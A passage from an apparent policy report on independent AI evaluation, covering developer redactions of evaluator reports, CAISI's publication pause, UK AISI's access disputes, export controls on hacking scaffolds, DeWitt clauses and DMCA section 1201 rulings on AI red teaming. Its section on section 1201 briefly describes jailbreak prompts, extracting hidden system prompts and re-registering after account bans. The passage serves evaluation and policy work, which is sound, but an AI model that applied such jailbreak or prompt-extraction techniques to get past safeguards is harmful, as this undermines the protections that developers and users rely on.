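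A company's own summary can lose information too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it sounded more certain than the company was. METR could point this out only because it had seen both versions.

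### Whether governments face the same terms

Given these examples, developers probably ask public evaluators for something similar, since the same companies are protecting the same secrets. The examples also show that a developer will accept a critical conclusion in public, at least from an evaluator whose reputation it values, while withholding much of the evidence.

The documents that the US and UK governments have published don't show what terms CAISI or UK AISI has agreed to. Those terms could leave a government evaluator with more or less freedom to publish than a nonprofit has. A government can protect a developer's information with criminal penalties for leaks and secure places to work, so the developer may need less control over the report. But officials who face those penalties may cut more than the developer asks them to. A public evaluator may also publish less because it can pass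 the full findings to ministers or security agencies, whereas a nonprofit has influence mainly through what it publishes.

Readers of a government assessment cannot tell from the text whether a developer had a right to edit it. A public evaluator could fix this with little effort, and without revealing any prompts or code, by stating who reviewed the draft, what the reviewers could ask to have removed, and whether the removals changed how well the evidence supports the conclusion. METR already does most of this.

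### The order to CAISI to stop publishing

In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause, which was unrelated to any company's rights, came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

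The order was reportedly issued because of national security and the risk of misuse, so it would have applied even if Anthropic had wanted CAISI to publish its results on Mythos. If the order were lifted, CAISI still could not publish a developer's prompts, because the Trade Secrets Act would protect them.

An instruction not to publish a report does not classify it. If someone requests one of the unpublished reports under the Freedom of Information Act, CAISI cannot refuse merely because officials told it to pause. It has to rely on an exemption, such as those for classified material, company secrets or internal deliberations. The pause may therefore be weaker in law than in practice, although a requester might need to go to court to find out.

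Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected later that month in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. He added that CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, and its reports of security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, help businesses avoid unsafe products. He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted the administration's security concerns, but asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

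Budd's argument is strongest for work that reveals little an attacker could use. A report that a Chinese model has weak safeguards warns its customers, and the model is already public. A detailed account of how an unreleased American model broke into a network would reveal more, and Budd's wording leaves room to withhold it. A blanket pause stops both kinds of report, whereas a narrower order could have held back working attacks and the tools that produced them while letting CAISI release scores, general methods and warnings.

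As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have announced an end to the pause. CAISI has published some work since June but does not seem to have resumed public reports on leading American models. The White House finished the testing framework in August, so the need to set it up no longer explains the lack of reports, although officials may consider the order's implementation unfinished.

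### The companies' reasons and the evaluators' conditions

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's solution is to show the evidence to outside evaluators and have them publish their reasoning. Its reason for the METR redactions, however, mixes commercial and safety concerns: the redacted material could speed up other AI developers. A company that thinks AI is advancing too fast can call this a safety concern, but it would also give this reason if it wanted to protect its lead.

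How long material should stay secret depends on whether the reason is commercial or security-related. If the only reason is commercial, an evaluator could agree to withhold a scaffold's prompts for a year and then publish them. A working method for attacking hospital networks may stay dangerous as long as hospitals run the same software. If a redaction clause covers both with a single term such as "confidential information", the evaluator cannot publish the prompts while withholding the attack method. A better clause would require the company to state its reason for each redaction.

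The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since evaluators need to work with several developers to become good at their job. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would reduce this risk, but it would also leave fewer people who can compare companies. Having observers in the room has a different drawback, because employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague. Neither measure requires control over the finished report, which is a poor way to stop leaks because someone can pass a secret to a rival without publishing it.

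Reuters points out that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. This is often true of elicitation. If a developer has found an inexpensive way to double a model's hacking score, the method is valuable to competitors, useful to criminals and central to any accurate account of what the model can do. An evaluator could publish the higher score without the method, but then other researchers could not check the score.

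The AI Evaluator Forum, which brings together groups that test AI, answered the companies in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to release both findings and evidence. It allows only a time-limited redaction process to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. It also asks companies to limit nondisclosure agreements and to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.

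One of the conditions is that evaluators should have the same tools as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. This would directly help evaluators get access to scaffolds, because a natural reading of "tools" includes the developer's best elicitation software, which most government agreements do not clearly cover.

The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that developers and evaluators could adopt more widely. Its early users included the AI evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio. With a shared standard, each evaluator would not have to negotiate its publication rights alone with a company that can choose someone else. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. AEF-1 does not bind governments, but a public evaluator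 could copy its terms into its own agreements.

| Terms | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm what its staff said |
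| Anthropic with new evaluators | Unclear, but it reviews and approves the report | Unclear |
| The forum's conditions | Only material that threatens the listed critical interests, within a time limit | Its methods, its access and the wider terms of the evaluation |

The forum's wording is stricter than METR's terms with Anthropic but does not specify who decides whether an interest is "critical". If the company decides, it could remove most of the evidence. A public evaluator is well placed to insist on making that decision itself, perhaps after hearing from the company, because its staff already have a legal duty to protect real trade secrets.

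Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. Companies learn safety methods from each other mainly through public documents, since legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Publication also brings in scientists who have no stake in a developer's success and lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

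Her point about evaluating the evaluators applies to governments, which often have no competitor that can repeat their tests. Her point about companies learning from each other somewhat weakens her case, because a rival that can learn from a detailed report how to monitor its models may also learn how to build better ones, which is the harm that Anthropic cites.

### Parliament's request for the full report

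Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic in November 2026 for the unredacted METR report and promised to keep it confidential. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White called the redacted information highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

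Byrne replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of a publication, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee that has to scrutinise the risks.

Byrne is right that the two are different. A committee of MPs does not build AI models, so showing it the report would not in itself speed up a competitor. But Anthropic has some reason for caution that its letter did not mention. Parliamentary privilege protects committees from being sued over what they publish, and in 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook papers that a California court had sealed. Byrne's committee could reduce this worry by reading the report on Anthropic's premises without taking a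 copy. Select committees can also formally demand documents, but Parliament has few practical ways to punish a company that refuses.

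## Sharing tools and results between countries

A government that is allowed to use a scaffold often has no right to give it to another government. The licence may cover only one agency or territory, and a confidentiality clause may require the owner's consent to share it. Export law may restrict the software, and officials may have classified the test results. AI testing also has no equivalent of the OECD system under which countries accept each other's chemical safety data.

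### One request, four checks

Suppose CAISI has licensed a hacking scaffold from an American security firm and used it to test a developer's unreleased model. UK AISI wants to reproduce the score, so it asks CAISI for the scaffold and the full transcripts.

CAISI would first check the licence. An ordinary commercial licence covers the agency that bought it and forbids redistribution. If it also limits use to the agency's own staff, a British researcher could not use the copy even while visiting CAISI. UK AISI could try to buy its own licence, but the firm may refuse. Whether Britain can have the tool may also depend on which US department paid for it. If the Defense Department had shared the cost of developing the scaffold, the department would usually hold rights for "government purposes", which the standard defence clause defines to include transfers to foreign governments.

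The transcripts contain the firm's prompts and the output of an unreleased model, so CAISI needs consent from both the firm and the developer. Both will want to know whether a journalist could obtain the material under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. The Act has exemptions for company secrets, and section 27 also protects information that another state supplied in confidence, subject to a public interest test. CAISI could also remove the prompts and send the rest. UK AISI could then check whether CAISI had marked the answers correctly, but it could not rerun the test.

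Under American export law, showing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. UK AISI may employ non-British staff, and giving them the code could need separate permission. CAISI would probably find an exception for a transfer to Britain, but it would first have to determine the scaffold's export category.

The last check is classification. Suppose the NSA has used the scaffold on real networks and classified the flaws it found, and some of those flaws appear in the transcripts. The NSA then decides whether Britain may see them, whatever CAISI and the firm want. Britain has a good chance of seeing them because the two countries' intelligence agencies routinely share secrets. But UK AISI would normally need the NSA's approval again before passing the material to a third country.

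UK AISI would probably get the scores, settings and edited transcripts first, and the scaffold only if it signed its own licence. The approvals could easily take longer than the few weeks before the model's release. Even if every approval were granted, CAISI would still want to know how well UK AISI could protect an effective hacking tool from theft. If CAISI had used an open-source scaffold such as Inspect, only the transcripts would need much checking.

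### What the joint testing exercises shared

Governments have already tested models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has published reports on three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses those reports to work out each member's role, and the table mostly follows its records.

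| Exercise | Models | Tests and tools | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, a pilot | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, including one in 14 languages | The United States, Britain and Singapore |
| February 2025, languages and cybersecurity | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | More than 6,000 translated prompts on Singapore's Moonshot platform, plus cybersecurity benchmarks | Singapore for languages, with separate tests by Japan and Australia; Britain for cybersecurity |
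| July 2025, AI agents | Two unnamed agents and two unnamed judges in the fraud and data-leak tests | 158 tasks on fraud and data leaks, run on Moonshot with a simple scaffold, plus cybersecurity tests | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and Korea; Britain for cybersecurity, with runs by Australia and the EU AI Office |

The agent exercise is the most relevant to elicitation because it needed a scaffold. According to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the participants built a simple one for the exercise. The scaffold gave the model a choice of tools and told it to think step by step, plan before each action and reflect on earlier ones. The tools in the fraud and data-leak tests were simulated, so an agent that tried to send someone's money to a criminal moved no real money. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks, and the rest came from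 public datasets, often with changes.

The network published a long report on the method, with appendices on individual languages, prompt variations and bugs in the virtual machines used for the cybersecurity tests. But the report describes the models behind the two agents only as "larger, closed-weights" and "smaller, open-weights", so an outside team could repeat the method but not reproduce the scores. This matters less than it would in an assessment of a particular model, because the exercise was mainly about how to test agents.

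The participants avoided most of the problems in the CAISI example by using public datasets, a purpose-built scaffold and, in the first two exercises, models whose weights anyone could download. Their success shows that governments can work together on methods and open tools. None of the published exercises appears to have involved a security firm's scaffold or the transcripts of an unreleased model, so they provide little evidence about whether governments could share such material.

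### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues found that in every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Other members had mixed roles. In the agent exercise, Kenya wrote tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them within its own framework. The reports mention no right for Kenya to rerun the tests or reuse the tools.

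Four institutes did substantial design work in that exercise without leading it, and Kenya's is the only one of them with no recorded model runs. Limited computing power, limited access to the models or an agreed division of labour could each explain this. Lack of money doesn't fully explain it, because Canada has no recorded runs in any exercise either, and a restrictive software licence doesn't explain it, because Moonshot is open source. A government may therefore have the right to use a scaffold but still be unable to reproduce a test.

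Automated judges in the agent exercise disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge. In most risk categories, the judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring system. Adan and colleagues note that the records do not show that this division of work caused the errors.

The study is also limited by its reliance on documents. It may have missed runs that nobody recorded, and it cannot show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role. Its conclusion that evaluators without their own infrastructure lack independence is partly true by definition, because the study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The most important limit for this report is that the contract terms are undisclosed, so the study cannot show whether a developer's licence prevented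 any institute from running a model.

Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models, writing down how long that access lasts, and letting participants keep the datasets and tools they helped build. With open tools, this requires little beyond computing time. With a proprietary scaffold, the organisers would have to negotiate a licence before the exercise began and name every participant in it, since the owner would have less reason to extend it afterwards.

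### The June restriction on foreign users

Foreign evaluators also need access to the model itself, which a government can cut off without changing any licence. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive to Anthropic covering Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive applied to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

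The directive, as Anthropic reported it, made no exception for foreign governments or evaluators. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch, but no public account shows whether the directive interrupted further tests. Britain asked for an exemption, and *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Washington saw "zero chance" of one.

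The effect on the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is better documented. Anthropic had invited it to join Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos to find and fix security flaws. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that ENISA learned a week after the directive that it would not get access. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to an earlier preview version.

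In late June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). A letter of 30 June then ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Techzine reports that Fable 5 returned widely but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks.

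The directive rested on the department's power to control exports of sensitive technology, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains. It did not depend on intellectual property or a breach of contract. The department could probably restrict a scaffold in a similar way, although there is no sign that it has. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If a tool owner adopted such checks, an institute with staff from several countries might have to identify the scaffold's users to the owner before it could start work.

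### The request to let American agencies test first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI beforehand. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain the decision at the time, but its announcement said that only a set of American organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to include more partners.

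On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official explained it by saying, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

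The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the British government said UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that autumn. Either American agencies had finished with Astra first, or officials had not applied the policy consistently.

The dispute was about models and national interest. None of the reports mentions a scaffold, a licence or a company's trade secrets, and both developers had voluntarily let UK AISI test earlier models. More generous terms from the companies would therefore not have removed the obstacle. The White House made a request, not an order, so the companies could in principle have refused. However, the June directive had shown what the government could do to a developer it disagreed with.

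The American argument has some merit, because if a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the government has good reason to fix its own systems before more people get access. But this is a better reason for briefly delaying public access than for excluding a close ally's testers, who could work under the same confidentiality rules as CAISI's. Delaying the ally's access also means losing a second opinion when it is most useful. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called withholding Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. In April, UK AISI had tested the Mythos preview and found that it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

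The administration has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. Developers can again give UK AISI early access to models without going against the administration, according to Reuters' account of that report, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The reversal removes the White House's objection but does not give UK AISI a right to access any model.

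Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that the Mythos 5.1 episode showed the need for compulsory testing. A British law could require developers to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it could not permit an American company to break an American export order. A company caught between the two might leave the British market. The University of Surrey describes a paper, written in response to the June restriction, that recommends access guarantees between governments rather than through commercial contracts. Guarantees between governments make sense because only the US government can promise not to block access. But such a promise would be only as reliable as the administration that gave it, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the current administration's approach volatile.

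The EU is also building its own testing capacity. Techzine reports that the European Commission plans to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. Such a platform could reassure a developer or tool owner about leaks, but it would not help if the US government refused to let the model leave the country.

### Export controls on intrusion software

A hacking scaffold may itself face export controls. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries, including the United States, Britain and most EU members, coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each country puts the agreed list into its own law. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added controls related to "intrusion software".

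The definition of intrusion software has two parts. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program carries out someone else's instructions. The list does not control intrusion software itself. As first agreed, it covered systems specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technical knowledge needed to develop that software.

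Security researchers objected that this definition described the techniques of hacking rather than its purpose. Someone who reports a flaw often has to prove it is real by writing code that exploits it, and that code can meet the definition just as spyware does. When the Commerce Department proposed American rules in May 2015, researchers warned that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. The rules discouraged some work before they took effect in the United States. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, citing the legal complexity of moving research across borders.

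The department received hundreds of comments and did not bring the proposal into force. The United States reopened talks with the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to narrow the text. "Command and control" replaced the broader wording about operating intrusion software and communicating with it. New exemptions let people exchange technical knowledge to disclose a vulnerability to those who can fix it, or to respond to a cyber incident. Another exemption covered certain tools for software updates.

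The United States adopted the revised controls in a rule published in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule included a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows most exports without an individual licence. The exception excludes embargoed countries and many government users in countries of concern, and it doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool to interfere with a computer without its owner's permission.

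### Whether a hacking scaffold counts

Whether the controls cover a scaffold depends on what its makers designed it to do. A general ReAct loop with a command line is almost certainly outside the controls, even if a model can use it to break into a test machine, because nobody designed it specially for that. A tool that only searches code for flaws is probably outside them too.

A specialised agent like XBOW's is a harder case. If its scaffold helps a model write code that defeats a target's defences, then sends that code to the target and manages the result, the scaffold could plausibly count as software for generating and delivering intrusion software. Running it only on test machines would not change this, because the definition covers what the software does rather than who owns the target. The exporter could reply that the model writes the attack and the scaffold only connects it to tools.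 This argument is stronger for a generic scaffold that could be swapped for another than for one with attack modules built in. The drafters were thinking of spyware in 2013, and no regulator appears to have published a ruling on AI scaffolds.

A working exploit in a transcript is intrusion software, which the list does not control. But a long record of how the model developed the exploit, including failed attempts and corrections, might count as controlled technical knowledge. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure would cover sending that record to the company responsible for fixing the flaw. It applies less clearly when CAISI sends the record to UK AISI to compare scores, since neither institute is trying to fix the flaw.

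In the earlier example, CAISI could probably rely on the general cybersecurity exception even if the scaffold were on the list, because Britain is not a restricted destination and UK AISI would attack only machines it had permission to attack. Using the exception would still require legal advice, record-keeping and checks on staff, which could discourage a small institute or delay a test until after a model's release.

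American export rules generally do not apply to software that its owner has published for anyone to download. They therefore place more restrictions on a company that lends a hacking scaffold confidentially to an allied government than on one that posts it online. Publishing a dangerous tool would avoid the restrictions but increase the danger they exist to reduce. A better answer for such tools would be a licence exception for exchanges between public evaluators, with conditions on storage and onward transfer.

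## Security software: licences that forbid testing or publishing

Courts have ruled on almost no disputes over agent scaffolds, but software companies have used licences to control tests of their products since the 1980s. Database vendors banned customers from publishing speed comparisons, and two disputes over reviews of security software reached the courts. AI researchers have worried about an American ban on breaking software locks, though companies' terms of service have been the bigger obstacle.

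### The DeWitt clause

In the early 1980s, David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill wrote a set of speed tests for databases. They published results for several products, and Oracle's database did very badly. eWeek, which later interviewed DeWitt, reports that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of DeWitt's department. Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* relays a story that Ellison wanted DeWitt fired. Oracle then changed its licence to ban customers from publishing benchmarks without its permission, and most of its competitors did the same. The industry calls this ban a DeWitt clause.

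A typical DeWitt clause lets customers run tests but forbids them to share the results. SingleStore, in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*, admits that many published comparisons, including its own, call the competing product "DB-A" or leave it out. Readers have the same problem when an evaluator cannot name the scaffold it used. Cube points out in *DeWitt Clause, or Can You Benchmark a Database* that open-source licences do not contain DeWitt clauses. A critic can therefore publish a bad result for an open-source database but not for its proprietary competitor.

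Some vendors have dropped their bans on publishing benchmarks. Databricks announced in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) that it had removed its ban and added a "DeWitt Embrace Clause", which requires any competitor that publishes benchmarks of Databricks to let Databricks do the same. Small Datum (2021), a database blog, found that Snowflake's terms no longer had a ban and that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a reciprocal clause like Databricks's. When Snowflake disputed a result that Databricks had published, Snowflake told readers they could repeat its own test for about $300.

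AWS's terms have also required anyone who publishes a benchmark to include everything needed to replicate it. This is good scientific practice, but an evaluator that tests an AWS service with a confidential scaffold could have to publish prompts that the scaffold's owner wants kept secret.

Other vendors kept their bans, apparently including Oracle. Microsoft's licence for an older version of SQL Server, which Ozar quotes in *The DeWitt Clause*, required written approval to disclose results. In 2021, Small Datum rated Microsoft's cloud terms the most restrictive, followed by Google's. In a forum post titled *DeWitt Clause*, a customer who had read the terms for Google's Spanner database concluded that publishing results required Google's written consent. In April 2024, benchANT, a benchmarking firm, found that 4 of 13 databases used for AI search had terms that forbade publishing benchmarks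 or even running them. One was SingleStore, which had announced the end of its clause. An evaluator should therefore check the contract and not rely on a vendor's announcement.

### People v. Network Associates

Network Associates sold McAfee antivirus software and a firewall called Gauntlet. The court's opinion in *People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, published on FindLaw, reproduces a notice from many of the company's disks and its download page. The notice listed "rules and regulations" that banned customers from disclosing benchmark results or publishing reviews without the company's consent. In July 1999, the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including Gauntlet, apparently after asking for permission and being refused. Gauntlet did poorly, and the company protested by quoting the notice.

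New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Network Associates under state laws against deceptive business practices. He argued that the notice would make customers think a law prohibited reviews, so they would give up their right to publish. The company replied that the phrase plainly referred to its own rules, that nobody had shown it misled a customer, and that other software companies had similar bans.

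In January 2003, Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled for the state on narrow grounds. The notice told customers to read the licence in the box, but that licence did not mention reviews or benchmarks and said it was the entire agreement. Customers could therefore reasonably conclude that the ban came from someone other than the company. The state had to show only that the wording could deceive people. Shafer prohibited the company from selling software with the notice and ordered it to give the attorney general 30 days' warning before restricting the publication of tests or reviews again. She postponed a decision on penalties until the company had counted the copies it had sold.

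The ruling did not make DeWitt clauses illegal. Shafer called the ban unenforceable but did not explain why, as Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* points out. The most likely reason is that the ban was missing from the licence, and that reasoning would not help a tester whose licence contains one.

The company's president said it had only wanted reviewers to use the latest version, and a spokeswoman said it planned to appeal, according to CRN's *Judge*. By then the company had replaced the notice on some products with a request that testers contact it first to check they had the right version. A scaffold's owner could reasonably ask testers to do the same.

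Congress later went further than the New York court with the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop people from publishing reviews or performance assessments. However, the Act protects only reviews by individuals and does not cover negotiated contracts, so a government agency probably cannot rely on it.

### CrowdStrike v. NSS Labs

In April 2016, the security company CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs, a testing firm, to test its Falcon software privately. CrowdStrike thought the tests were inaccurate, partly because they counted legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. While they were discussing a third round, NSS said it would also test Falcon publicly. CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS got the software through a reseller. CrowdStrike's standard terms prohibited customers from giving outsiders access to the software or carrying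 out "any competitive analysis".

CrowdStrike sued NSS on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS was due to present its results at a major security conference. CrowdStrike claimed that NSS had broken the private testing agreement, caused a customer to break its contract and taken trade secrets. It asked for an emergency order to stop publication.

In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the federal district court in Delaware refused to block the report. The private agreement barred NSS from using confidential information from the private test in a public one, but the court was not convinced that NSS had done this. Even if NSS had wrongly kept a copy of Falcon, CrowdStrike could seek money damages later. The court accepted that Falcon's threat-detection methods were trade secrets, but NSS had tested Falcon from the outside, by attacking it and recording what it caught, and the report did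 not reveal how Falcon worked. The court also noted that CrowdStrike could publicly rebut a wrong result, whereas a delayed report might be worthless because security products change so quickly.

NSS published its report on schedule. Falcon ranked 12th of 13 products, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*.

CrowdStrike later added a fraud claim to the lawsuit. It alleged that NSS had paid a consultant to find a company that would order a trial licence and hand over the login details, while hiding NSS's involvement. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2018), the court allowed this claim and the one about the customer's contract to proceed. The court had to treat CrowdStrike's allegations as true at that stage, so it did not find that NSS had committed fraud. It held only that a purchase order can be fraudulent if someone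 arranged it to hide the real buyer, even if every statement in it is accurate.

The companies settled in May 2019. NSS retracted the results, apologised and said that it had not configured Falcon properly "with prevention capabilities enabled", as Dark Reading reported in *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). CrowdStrike's lawyers, Tyz Law Group, say in *Injunction & Public Apology* that they later won legal fees and an injunction enforcing the settlement. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether NSS had deceived CrowdStrike or whether the ban on competitive analysis was valid.

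The retraction is weak evidence about Falcon's quality, since NSS made it to end a lawsuit. If the retraction was accurate, NSS measured a badly configured product and published the result as the product's performance, which is the same kind of mistake an evaluator makes by testing a model with a poor scaffold. The owner's help might have prevented this, but by then the owner was trying to stop the test.

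NSS had also sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. NSS alleged that they had agreed to allow tests only by firms that followed the organisation's protocol. The Justice Department filed a statement in the case, and NSS dropped the suit in December 2019 (NSS Labs, 2019). AI developers that jointly decide who may test their models could face similar accusations.

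### Software locks and the exemption for security research

An evaluator that may publish its results can still face legal trouble over how it got them. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing encryption and other technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

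One exemption covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. It could let an evaluator decrypt a scaffold on its own machine to look for security flaws. It probably would not cover decrypting the scaffold to find out why it scores so highly, because that is not a search for security flaws.

The Act also has a permanent exception for authorised investigative, protective, intelligence and information security work by government employees and contractors. The exception defines information security as finding and fixing weaknesses in the government's own computers. CAISI might therefore need to describe a test of a commercial model as investigative or protective work to use the exception.

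In 2023, a petitioner named Jonathan Weiss asked for a new exemption from section 1201 for research on bias in AI models. The security company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported a wider version that would cover many kinds of AI red teaming (attacking a system to find out how it can go wrong). In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Register considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but found that section 1201 was not what prevented it.

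Supporters had named three barriers, and the Register rejected each in turn.

- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account logs in with valid credentials. This may break the company's terms, but most courts have held that it does not bypass a lock.
- **Rate limits.** These slow users down but do not control access to a work. Researchers who space out their requests are complying with the limit.
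- **Safeguards.** A jailbreak prompt, which persuades a model to give an answer it would normally refuse, goes through the system like any other prompt. Users don't need a key or password to get past the safeguards, and countless ordinary prompts pass through them.

The real obstacle was companies' power to suspend accounts on the platforms they controlled. One research team had cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. An exemption would not have restored the team's access. The Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said that refusing the exemption was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

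The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register, thought that using a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt would count as bypassing a digital lock. The Register thought this unlikely, but its recommendation does not bind the courts, so the point still matters for scaffolds. Under the Register's reasoning, a tester with the company's permission does not need an exemption and so avoids the question.

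Supporters took the refusal as good news. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, emphasised that common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. The U.S. Copyright Office is now preparing the next round of exemptions, which will apply from October 2027. It intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, so the security research exemption should continue.

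### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because, as the paper points out, legal protection alone does not stop a company from cutting off access.

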